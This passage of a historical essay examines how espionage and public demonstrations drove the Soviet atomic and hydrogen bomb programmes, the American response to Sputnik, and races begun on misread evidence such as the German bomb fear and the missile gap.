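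| Uranium | Enough uranium-235 for experiments | Geological surveys at home, and mines in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries |

The edict freed the directorate from the usual staffing controls and barred every outside organisation from interfering in the work, or even asking about it, without special permission. The Special Committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories to take over. In 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in uranium mining. Comparing that figure with the hundred people in Kurchatov's laboratory does not give a true growth rate, because it covers a far wider range of work, but it does show how far the project had moved from the laboratory into industry.

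One clause put Beria in charge of foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, with orders to obtain more complete technical and economic information. Alarm at the bomb thus led the Soviet government to seek more knowledge about it. The United States had already made some of this information public on 12 August in the Smyth Report, an official history of its project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report described the reactors that made plutonium and the main methods of separating uranium, though it left out implosion. A government with no spies could learn from it which methods had worked, which the Farm Hall physicists had spent an evening trying to guess. The Soviet government already knew a good deal of this, but it had the report translated and printed for its scientists and engineers, most of whom could not see the stolen documents.

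The design of the first Soviet bomb came from the stolen material. On 9 April 1946 the USSR Council of Ministers created a design bureau, KB-11, as the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos (*Issues of Laboratory No.2*, 1946). In June it ordered KB-11 to build two bombs, code-named RDS-1 and RDS-2 (*On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons*, 1946). They were to be modelled on the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico and the uranium bomb that they had dropped on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union exploded RDS-1 on 29 August 1949. Goncharov, who later worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb project, acknowledges in *The Race Accelerates* that RDS-1 duplicated Fat Man, the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki.

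Espionage provided the design, but the demonstrations made it safer to copy. A stolen blueprint may contain mistakes, or an enemy may have planted it, and by several accounts Beria suspected for years that the atomic reports were disinformation. The test in New Mexico and the bombing of Nagasaki showed that an implosion bomb worked. In the decision model, the spies had cut the cost of the attempt (c), and the explosions raised the chance that copying the design would succeed (p). Scientists who had read the stolen papers probably learned less from the explosions than the politicians did.

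### How much time the spies saved

In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which implies that spying saved it two to three years.

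The main evidence that Soviet scientists could have managed alone is a bomb of their own design, which they tested on 24 September 1951. It was lighter than the copy of Fat Man and had a yield of about 38 kilotons of TNT, nearly twice the copy's. It was called RDS-2, a name first used for a uranium bomb ordered in 1946. The test date doesn't show exactly when an unaided Soviet programme would have succeeded, because the bomb's designers had learned from building and testing the American design. Without that experience they might have taken longer, but they might also have finished sooner if they had not spent so much effort on the copy.

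The Soviet uranium shortage makes the estimates even more uncertain. Making plutonium for a bomb requires a reactor with many tons of uranium, and the Soviet Union started with very little. In 1945 Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov reportedly said had saved about a year. The first Soviet reactor to produce plutonium for weapons did not start until June 1948. If the plutonium could not have been ready before the middle of 1949 whatever the designers did, the stolen design saved two years only if they would have needed until 1951 to devise a bomb unaided. If they would have finished their own design by 1949, the stolen one saved no time, although stolen information about reactors and plutonium could still have saved time elsewhere in the programme.

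German specialists also helped. Pavel Oleynikov, who worked at one of Russia's nuclear weapons centres, wrote in 2000 that the Soviets did not need the Germans to build a bomb but that German contributions certainly sped up the project. Written descriptions leave out much of the practical skill needed to make a weapon, so even a complete set of plans would have left Soviet engineers with years of work.

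### Would Stalin have built the bomb anyway?

Soviet work before August 1945 supports the view that he would have. The Soviet Union had a laboratory, a detailed description of the American design and an approved expansion of uranium mining. It would also have known about the American bomb even if the United States had never dropped one. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled in his memoirs that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, agreed afterwards to tell Kurchatov to hurry. Zhukov's account is plausible, but he wrote it long after the event, so it is weaker evidence than the May decree.

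None of this shows that Stalin would have launched a crash programme in 1945 without Hiroshima. The May measures enlarged an existing project. The August edict removed Vannikov from the munitions ministry, rearranged part of the planning system and gave the bomb priority in a country ruined by war. The edict came only two weeks after Hiroshima, and no technical discovery in those weeks explains such a change.

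The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because this time the intelligence came years before any demonstration. According to Goncharov, reports on an American "superbomb" began to reach Moscow in 1945. Soviet scientists discussed them that December, but the government organised no work. In 1948 further documents from Fuchs led to resolutions whose stated aim was only to test existing data on whether such a bomb was feasible, much like the task set for the Academy of Sciences in 1942. By the middle of 1949 officials had recommendations for a research programme but still waited. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would continue its work on the weapon. The Special Committee discussed a Soviet project within four days, and on 26 February the government resolved to build a hydrogen bomb.

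Truman's statement was an announcement rather than a demonstration, and part of the delay may have been because Soviet scientists were busy with the atomic bomb until the previous August. Even so, on both occasions the Soviet government funded a study because of stolen information and decided to build just after a public American act. Stalin would probably have wanted an atomic bomb once he knew the United States had one, but without Hiroshima he might well have pursued it more slowly.

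The Soviet success then had a similar effect on Washington. Truman announced work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet test and four days after Fuchs signed his confession. Six weeks later, he ordered an all-out programme. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, say the Fuchs case definitely influenced that order. It did so partly because of a belief that Fuchs had given the Soviets useful secrets about hydrogen bombs, which Hirsch and Mathews think was mistaken.

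### What a hydrogen bomb leaves in the air

Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. Edward Teller's original American design, the "classical Super", was a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An atomic bomb would heat part of it enough to start fusion, which would then spread through the rest. In 1950, calculations by Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that this would not work. Starting the reaction would take enormous amounts of tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The reactor capacity needed to make one kilogram of tritium could instead have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Even if fusion started, the fuel would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. Hans Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been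 wrong".

Ulam and Teller found a solution in early 1951. In their design, an atomic bomb, the primary, sits apart from the fusion fuel, the secondary. X-rays from the primary compress the fuel to a very high density before it ignites, so it loses heat more slowly. The United States first tested the idea at full scale on 1 November 1952, in a shot called Mike at Enewetak in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of about 10.4 million tons of TNT.

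Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Mike test, rather than Fuchs, revealed the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs, they say, knew only the failed design, whereas the radioactive debris that Mike scattered around the world contained evidence of extreme compression. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, had urged the government to postpone the test because it would help the Soviets. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, later said his advisory panel had expected the Soviets to learn a lot from it. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the debris could have revealed the "key to the whole business". He thought a competent team would need about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike.

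The physics of this claim is sound up to a point. Mike's debris contained fermium-255, an element nobody had seen before. It formed when uranium-238 nuclei absorbed 17 neutrons one after another during the explosion. *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb* (De Geer, 1991) uses this to estimate how tightly the fuel was compressed. At least 2 moles of neutrons (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ particles) must have passed through every square centimetre of the uranium around the fuel. If fusion supplied half the energy, the explosion burned about 60 kilograms of deuterium and released about 10,000 moles of neutrons. At 2 moles per square centimetre, they would cover 5,000 square centimetres, the surface of a sphere with a radius of about 20 centimetres. Sixty kilograms of deuterium in that sphere would have a density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, 13 times that of liquid deuterium. Only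 a tenth to a fifth of the fuel probably burned, so the sphere held far more than 60 kilograms, and the true compression was around a hundredfold.

But De Geer, who analysed fallout for Sweden's defence research establishment, doubts that this would have revealed the design. Swedish theorists had worked out for themselves that the fuel needed compressing, but did not think of using X-rays from a separate bomb. The discovery of fermium in the debris was published in 1955, yet outsiders did not understand the design for more than twenty years.

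De Geer suggests that the decisive clue was plutonium left over from the primary. If the primary had sat against the fusion fuel, neutrons would have destroyed at least 91 per cent of its plutonium. Finding a substantial amount intact would suggest that the two stages were far apart or well shielded from each other, and an analyst would then have to ask how the energy got from one to the other. The measurement is difficult because most of the plutonium in the debris comes from uranium that has absorbed a neutron. That uranium turns into neptunium-239, which decays into plutonium with a half-life of 2.36 days, so an analyst has to measure the neptunium within a few weeks to know how much plutonium to subtract. De Geer tested the idea on a Chinese explosion of 1976, using samples that Swedish aircraft had collected within days. About 16 per cent of the plutonium, some 8 kilograms, had come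 from the primary.

Soviet scientists do not appear to have had a usable sample from Mike. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), a top-secret report from February 1955, describes the American tests of spring 1954 as the first whose debris the Soviet Union had studied comprehensively. It had collected some material from Mike, but only in March 1953. The sample's radioactivity was about half a microcurie, and a thorough analysis required about 50. By then, four months after the explosion, less than one neptunium atom in a trillion would have remained, so the evidence of separate stages that De Geer describes had gone.

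The 1954 effort was much larger. Aircraft carrying filters flew about 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China. The clouds were roughly a hundred times less radioactive than expected. Kurchatov and colleagues looked for uranium-237, which forms in large amounts when very fast neutrons from fusion strike ordinary uranium, and compared it with barium-140, a common product of fission. The ratio was 0.16 for an ordinary Soviet atomic bomb and between 0.9 and 1.9 for the three American explosions they studied most closely. They correctly concluded that all three were thermonuclear.

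They also judged the American bombs to be similar to the Layer Cake, which the Soviet Union had tested on 12 August 1953. The Layer Cake was a single-stage weapon that used conventional explosives to compress layers of fusion fuel and uranium. The American bombs had two stages, so the analysis missed the most important difference. Measuring plutonium directly might have helped, but the air already contained too much of it from earlier explosions. That report may not cover everything Soviet scientists tried, but it is a technical document written at the time, which makes it better evidence of what they had collected than Bethe's judgement, decades later, about what a capable team could have done.

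The tests influenced the Soviet programme in other ways. A month after Mike, Beria ordered his scientists to make every effort to complete the Layer Cake, because he believed the Americans had tested something similar. His order made their work more urgent but gave them no reason to change the design. The next big American test, Bravo, on 1 March 1954, helped to give them one. Soviet theorists had recently proved that their version of the classical Super would not work, and they were losing hope of making the Layer Cake much more powerful. Accounts of Bravo's size convinced them that an effective design existed, and by elimination it had to have two stages. Goncharov dates their discovery of compression by radiation to March and April 1954, before most of the debris flights.

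The Soviet route to the two-stage hydrogen bomb is probably the best example in the nuclear record of an existence proof helping scientists to find a method. It helped because they had already ruled out the alternatives. Some of them had been pressing for a two-stage bomb since before the Mike test, and a design from January 1954 had everything except compression by radiation. Goncharov, who worked on the resulting bomb and had reason to stress its originality, nevertheless reports that the documents Fuchs supplied in 1948 included a design for the igniting stage that used compression by radiation. Soviet scientists set it aside as an unnecessarily complicated backup. They had therefore held a crucial part of the answer for six years without recognising its use, and Hirsch and Mathews were too quick to call Fuchs's hydrogen bomb secrets worthless.

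Debris seems to have helped Britain more. Hirsch and Mathews found that British scientists learned the key to the design from the fallout of the Soviet test of November 1955, using samples that the United States had given them. Britain tested its first fusion device in May 1957. De Geer suggests that France took eight years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb partly because it did not collect foreign debris carefully enough. China took less than three years, but it may have had earlier Soviet help as well as foreign publications to study, so its speed is weak evidence of the value of fallout.

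## Sputnik: what American engineers learned and what Congress paid for

American rocket engineers knew that a satellite was possible more than a decade before Sputnik. In 1945 Wernher von Braun, who had led the design of Germany's V-2 missile, told an American intelligence team that multistage rockets could reach orbit. A US Navy committee recommended a satellite programme that October, according to *U.S. satellite proposals, 1945-49*. In May 1946 Project RAND, a research group then inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, finished *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship*, a study for the Army's air staff. RAND thought the United States could launch a satellite in 1951. But the idea's supporters had little political influence, as Ryan and Keeley explain in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), and the government did not seriously consider going into space until 1950.

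### What Washington knew before the launch

The project advanced through the International Geophysical Year, a joint research programme of nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. In October 1954 an international council of scientists called for satellites to be launched during that period. President Eisenhower approved an American one in May 1955. The policy paper he approved noted that the first country to succeed would gain considerable prestige, and Nelson Rockefeller, one of his assistants, called the effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose". The White House announced the plan on 29 July, and the Soviet government soon announced that it intended to launch a satellite too.

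The Army offered to launch a satellite with its existing Redstone missile. The Eisenhower administration instead chose Vanguard, a Naval Research Laboratory project that promised better instruments but needed a largely new rocket and would not be ready before 1958, a year after the Army's satellite. The administration wanted the satellite to look scientific, and it did not want to slow down its military missiles or expose their technology.

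The Army soon showed that it could have launched a satellite. On 20 September 1956 its Jupiter-C, a rocket based on the Redstone, flew about 5,400 kilometres and reached a height of about 1,100 kilometres. *Eisenhower for Our Time* recounts that officials had warned von Braun, by then working for the Army, not to slip a satellite into the nose cone. Four days after Sputnik, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower there was no doubt that a Redstone could have orbited a satellite "a year or more ago".

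American intelligence also expected a Soviet attempt. In December 1955 an official estimate said the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 another said it could do so that year. In May Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Eisenhower that the U-2 spy plane had found activity at a second Soviet missile site, which some of his analysts connected with a satellite. A report in July quoted a Soviet scientist as saying the launch would come in September or October. But the Americans had no firm date, and a CIA report on 30 September gave the impression that no launch was imminent.

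Ryan and Keeley, writing in the CIA's own journal, consider this a successful warning. The National Security Archive (2020), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, lists Sputnik among the Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. Both descriptions are fair, because the analysts knew roughly when the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite but not when it would do so. One of them, Herbert Scoville, later admitted that they had "no really hard facts". The missing date matters in judging the CIA, but American officials clearly believed a satellite was feasible.

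### What the launch revealed about Soviet rockets

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's brother, wrote in *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957), the day after the launch, that it involved "no basic discovery". At *The President's News Conference* (1957) on 9 October, Eisenhower said that scientists were pleased to have proof that a satellite would orbit. He also acknowledged that the launch proved the Soviets had rockets with "very powerful thrust".

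The most important thing Sputnik revealed was the thrust of the Soviet rocket. The satellite weighed about 84 kilograms, and Eisenhower said that as far as he knew the United States was not planning to launch anything so heavy. The next day, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), he told his advisers that a Soviet academician had suggested somebody in America had misplaced a decimal point. The advisers seemed to accept the weight. Quarles told them that Soviet long-range rocketry was even more advanced than the United States had believed. Sputnik II, launched on 3 November carrying a dog, weighed about 508 kilograms. Lifting it required at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an intercontinental missile 8,000 kilometres.

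A heavy satellite was poor evidence of a usable weapon, though, because Sputnik did not test whether a missile could land near its target or whether its warhead could survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. Eisenhower made the point about accuracy at his news conference, but many Americans took the satellite as proof that the Soviet Union already had a working intercontinental missile. That belief fed the later scare over a "missile gap". The council did not know that the Soviet rocket was so large partly because Soviet engineers had not learned to make their instruments small and light. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Soviet guidance also lagged behind American guidance, and Soviet nuclear warheads were still too big for the nose cone.

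### Finding a position from a falling tone

The most useful technical lesson came from Sputnik's radio signal. On the Monday after the launch, William Guier and George Weiffenbach, young physicists at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, were surprised to find that none of their colleagues had tried to listen to the satellite, so they did. They recall in *Genesis of Satellite Navigation* that Sputnik transmitted about 1,000 hertz away from exactly 20 megahertz, so a receiver tuned to 20 megahertz produced an audible tone. The tone fell from about 1,500 hertz to about 500 as the satellite passed over.

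The fall was a Doppler shift, the same effect that lowers the pitch of a siren as an ambulance drives past. If a transmitter with frequency f approaches at speed v, the listener receives a frequency that is higher by about

f × v / c,

where c is the speed of light. As it moves away, the frequency is lower by the same amount. Sputnik's tone moved about 500 hertz to either side of its middle value. With f at 20 million hertz and c at 300,000 kilometres per second, that implies a speed of 7.5 kilometres per second, about right for an object in low orbit. The two physicists did a similar sum on the first evening and concluded that they really were hearing a satellite.

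They then realised that they could also work out the satellite's distance from how quickly the tone fell. The frequency falls fastest when the satellite is closest, at a rate of about f × v² / (c × d), where f is the transmitted frequency, v the satellite's speed, c the speed of light and d the distance at that point. At 500 kilometres the tone would drop by 7.5 hertz a second, and at 1,000 kilometres by half as much. Their laboratory already used this method to measure how closely a guided missile had passed its target.

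Over the next few months, with help from colleagues and a new computer, they showed that they could work out the satellite's whole orbit from a single pass. The calculation had nine unknowns, six describing the orbit and three describing effects such as the drift of the satellite's transmitter and the bending of its signal in the upper atmosphere. On 17 March 1958 Frank McClure, a senior colleague, asked them whether someone who already knew the orbit could use the signal to find the receiver's position. This problem had five unknowns, and a satellite that broadcast on two very stable frequencies would reduce them to three. The first simulations gave what the two physicists called "unbelievable accuracy".

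McClure knew that the Navy needed a way for submarines carrying its new Polaris missiles to fix their positions without being easy to detect. Over a weekend, he and Richard Kershner designed the essentials of Transit, a network of satellites that would let them fix their positions about once an hour anywhere on Earth. Kershner confirms in *Navigation Satellites* that the system grew out of the work on Sputnik. Guier and Weiffenbach trace the Global Positioning System partly to Transit.

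The physicists had used a Soviet satellite as a free scientific instrument, but none of this work taught Americans how to build one. Within months, an American satellite would have given them a signal to study, though it is less certain that anyone would have thought to use the signal this way. Every organisation officially responsible for tracking satellites had chosen to measure their direction with arrays of antennas. Guier and Weiffenbach thought they had been lucky to have only the Doppler shift to work with.

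### A precedent for flying over other countries

In 1955 American officials did not know whether governments would treat a satellite overhead as trespass, as they would a foreign aircraft. The policy paper of that May, reproduced by The Space Review, cited advice to re-examine international law on "Freedom of Space". The administration hoped that a harmless scientific satellite would establish the right to pass over other countries before the United States sent up satellites to photograph the Soviet Union. Historians disagree about how much this hope influenced the administration's choices.

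Sputnik was first to set the precedent for satellites flying over other countries. By 10 October it had passed over practically every country, and no government had protested. Quarles had already told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn", according to NASA, and Eisenhower had asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Quarles later repeated the argument to the Cabinet. In the Eisenhower Foundation's summary, the Soviet Union would now find it harder to object to foreign satellites over its territory.

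On 7 February 1958 Eisenhower's science adviser James Killian and Polaroid camera inventor Edwin Land proposed a camera satellite to the president. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) describes a satellite that would circle the Earth three times, give off no electronic signals and then eject its film in a capsule. The United States recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960.

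Here the United States learned how other governments would behave. In the decision model, that knowledge reduced the political obstacles to a project the Air Force had wanted since the 1940s.

### New programmes and old plans

The main American measures after Sputnik differed a good deal in how new they were.

| Measure | Date and money | What existed before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Army satellite | Order made public 8 November 1957; Explorer 1 in orbit 31 January 1958 | A rocket that had flown in 1956, and orders not to plan satellites for it |
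| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958; about $520 million at first | Separate missile and space projects in the armed services |
| NASA | Act signed 29 July 1958; agency opened 1 October | An aeronautics agency with about 8,000 staff and a budget of about $100 million |
| National Defense Education Act | Signed 2 September 1958; about $1 billion over four years | Decades of resistance in Congress to federal aid for schools |
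| National Science Foundation | Initially $40 million for fiscal 1958; $134 million for fiscal 1959 | A budget that had risen from $16 million to $40 million in fiscal 1957 |

The Army's satellite plan predated Sputnik. On the night of Sputnik, von Braun told the incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, that his team could put up a satellite in sixty days. It took 84 days after the order became public. One of its instruments, James Van Allen's radiation detector, had originally been meant for a Vanguard satellite. Vanguard's cost had been rising well before Sputnik. Eisenhower had approved $22 million in 1955, then $66 million, then $110 million, mostly for better instruments and tracking stations. He told reporters that nobody had ever asked for money to speed it up.

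ARPA and NASA were new organisations made largely from existing ones. Time reported that McElroy set up ARPA after Eisenhower decided to put all the Pentagon's work on outer space under the defence secretary. ARPA funded Transit, among other projects. NASA took over the old aeronautics agency and soon wanted the Army's rocket team too. In a *Memorandum of Conference with the President* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Killian says that the team would no longer have enough military work, and Eisenhower agrees that moving it seems reasonable. Although many of the engineers came from existing organisations, the decision to put a civilian agency in charge of exploring space was new.

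Congress departed more sharply from its past policy in education. The National Defense Education Act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages.

The science foundation's budget is harder to interpret because it had more than doubled the year before Sputnik and then stayed level. If it had grown by another $24 million in fiscal 1959, as it did in fiscal 1957, it would have reached $64 million, and Sputnik might explain the remaining $70 million of the rise. However, one increase followed by a flat year is very little to base a projection on.

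### Eisenhower's resistance and Kennedy's decision

Eisenhower spent much of this time trying to limit the response. On 10 October he told the National Security Council that the United States had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, feared that American scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, the head of the US Information Agency, asked whether the country should plan to be first with a crewed satellite or a flight to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the United States could not try to outdo the Soviet Union in every field.

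But he was already hedging. Two days before that meeting, he had asked for the Army's rocket to be made ready. Some of his allies wanted a satellite up quickly to hold spending down. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting* notes that William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, hoped an early success would stop demands on the budget from "going hog wild". *Eisenhower for Our Time* concludes that the president accepted more defence spending than he thought necessary and a larger federal role in education than he liked, but kept both well below what others were asking for. In the summer of 1959, while discussing military contracts for space work, he still objected that "even $500,000 is a lot of money", according to the Office of the Historian.

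Eisenhower never agreed to send astronauts to the Moon. By 1960 NASA was studying such a flight under the name Apollo, but his last budget, in January 1961, included no money to carry it out. President Kennedy also put off the decision that March. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba began at the Bay of Pigs and soon collapsed. On 20 April Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson, now his vice president, whether there was any space programme with dramatic results that the United States could win.

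The Moon was an attractive goal because neither country had a rocket nearly big enough for a landing, so the Soviet lead in thrust mattered less. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to a landing before the end of the decade. He requested another $531 million for the coming fiscal year and warned that the program would cost a further $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five years. NASA's annual budget rose from about $1 billion for fiscal 1961 to more than $5 billion by the middle of the decade.

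Sputnik made Apollo possible because it led to the creation of NASA, which could do the work. But Kennedy's speech proposing a moon landing came more than three and a half years after Sputnik, and both Eisenhower and Kennedy himself had declined to fund Apollo before then. The decision also required Gagarin's flight, the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and a president who cared more than Eisenhower did about being first.

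### Did the public panic?

Polls taken at the time make it hard to believe that ordinary Americans were terrified, as many accounts say. The Eisenhower Library's *Sputnik and Space Race* says they reacted with "a great deal of fear", and Ryan and Keeley, who take care to show that the government was calm, write that "Americans panicked". The social psychologist Donald Michael summarised the polls at a seminar in October 1958, recorded in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958).

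In one national polling firm's sample, 13 per cent of people thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. Gallup found that 60 per cent expected the next great advance to be American. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed the country could launch its own satellite within thirty days. Many people paid little attention. In Baltimore, only about 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and that figure barely changed after weeks of newspaper coverage.

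Several of these polls covered only a city or a state, and a question about national standing does not measure fear very well. The summaries also differ. Michael reported that half of a Gallup sample in Washington and Chicago saw a blow to American prestige, whereas *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, gives 43 per cent who saw a serious blow and 46 per cent who did not. The same book describes hundreds of letters to the White House that pleaded for more spending, some asking for higher taxes to pay for it. But people who write to a president are not a random sample, and some of the letters welcomed the satellite as a chance for peace.

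The historian Robert Divine thinks Eisenhower's restraint was wise but faults him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. More recently, the historian Yanek Mieczkowski has argued that most of them did not need convincing. He says politicians and journalists created the crisis, and defence companies and scientists saw a chance to get money out of it. The polls support Mieczkowski. So does Michael, who said a year after the launch that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged the public mood by the newspapers. In a mid-October report, reprinted by NASA, the US Information Agency said that "near-hysteria" in the United States was also making friendly countries more worried.

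However, politicians can have a political motive even when the public isn't frightened, because a senator who wrongly believes that voters are alarmed will vote for the same budget as one who is right. Eisenhower's approval rating did fall to the lowest of his presidency in the spring of 1958, but the country was in a recession by then, so Sputnik can't have been the only cause.

### How pure a case it is

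Before Sputnik's launch in October 1957, American officials had little doubt that a satellite would work, so proof that one did can hardly explain why Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act the following year.

The technical approach changed, with the first American satellite going up on an Army missile rocket instead of Vanguard. The Army had proposed this rocket in 1955 and flown it in 1956, so the Americans did not copy the idea from the Soviet Union, which had also used a military missile. Transit is the exception, because engineers developed its new technique by studying Sputnik itself.

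The money for student loans and basic research also suggests that Sputnik served as motivation, since neither has much to do with satellites. Some of the response was already under way before Sputnik, including Vanguard, the work on reconnaissance satellites and the growth of the science foundation, and American missiles already had top priority. The changes most likely to have resulted from Sputnik are therefore the education act, the creation of a civilian space agency and the permission to launch a satellite that von Braun had wanted for two years.

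Still, the motivation was not wholly separate from learning. Eisenhower's advisers had told him in 1955 that the first satellite would bring prestige, but he had not thought this worth much money or haste. The reaction around the world showed him that they had been right. In the decision model, part of the rise in V came from this better information about how much other people admired the achievement. The same reaction also changed how much some politicians wanted the prize, and the records do not show how much of the rise came from each. Sputnik is about as close to a pure case of motivation as history is likely to provide where building satellites is concerned, but it did teach Americans something about the value of being first.

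## Races that began without a demonstration or on a misreading of one

Sputnik was a real achievement, but rivals have also started expensive programmes when nobody had demonstrated anything, or when they badly misjudged what a demonstration meant.

### A German bomb that nobody was building

German scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. According to the Nuclear Museum, several European physicists, among them Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, were extremely worried that Germany would use it to make a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might become possible. His evidence about Germany was thin. He noted that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The Nuclear Museum quotes Robert Furman, who later ran foreign intelligence for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb,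 as saying that the project "was built on fear".

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. According to NIST, the American standards agency, Germany began with a two-year lead but slowed down just as the Americans were getting started. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that Germany gave up on a bomb in 1942 and never organised its research into an industrial programme. The Americans did not know this, and for most of the war the Manhattan Project's scientists and administrators "firmly believed" that they were racing Germany, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. The United States spent about $2 billion on the project.

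Nobody had shown that an atomic bomb would work, so American officials relied on theory, including the Maud Committee's report. In the decision model, their p was high enough on theory alone, and fear of Germany raised V because a German bomb could have decided the war.

In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched Europe for German nuclear work, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos once he learned there was no German bomb, but hardly anyone followed. The project continued without its original justification because the government had already built the factories and was still at war with Japan.

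### Counting Soviet missiles

The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. It began with a demonstration, the Soviet ICBM test of August 1957, shortly before the launch of Sputnik. The launches showed that Soviet rockets could fly, but not how many missiles the Soviet government would build.

One of the first alarming reports after Sputnik came from a study that began before the launch. The National Security Council authorised a study of fallout shelters and civil defence in April 1957, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. By November the study covered much more than shelters, and it became known as the Gaither report after the panel's chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) warned that the Soviet threat might become critical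 in 1959 or early 1960, when ICBMs could destroy American bombers on the ground. It proposed increasing the first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. Its measures would have cost $44 billion over five years, including $19 billion to strengthen the forces that deterred an attack. In the most expensive year, they would have added nearly a third to a defence budget of $38 billion.

The panel admitted in the same report that the United States had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It also wrote that it had found no evidence to refute the conclusion that Soviet intentions were expansionist, which put the burden of proof on doubters.

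American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The first three rows below show 1960 forecasts recorded in a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row comes from the national estimate of September 1961, made after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. It counts launchers instead of missiles on launchers.

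| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The early forecasts were based on very little evidence. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, mentions only a few test flights and rough estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that mass production had begun, and a CIA paper that June presented this as fact. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

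Self-interest may also have played a part. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the money for American missiles, made the highest forecasts. Bird and Bird treat that financial interest as a cause of bias, but Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, thought the Air Force had misread the evidence in good faith.

The evidence improved after August 1960, when the first successful Corona spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. One photograph could show a missile site, but analysts had to search most of the places where a site might be to show that there were few. The new estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), still claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely areas. The Air Force dissented and maintained that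 there were about 50 launchers.

According to the estimate, the count was low because the Soviet government decided in about 1958 to build only a few of its first ICBMs and concentrate on a better model. The first model was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely. The forecasters had correctly judged that the Soviet Union could make ICBMs, but they wrongly assumed that it would make as many of the first model as it could.

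### Why the American build-up continued

The real gap favoured the United States. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara says it took him and his deputy three or four weeks in early 1961 to discover this. He recalls that the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

President Kennedy nevertheless tripled the rate at which the Navy built Polaris missile submarines and doubled the capacity to produce the new Minuteman ICBM. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers (McNamara, 1967, *Mutual Deterrence*). The forces on alert alone carried over 2,200 weapons, and McNamara said that 400 of these could destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

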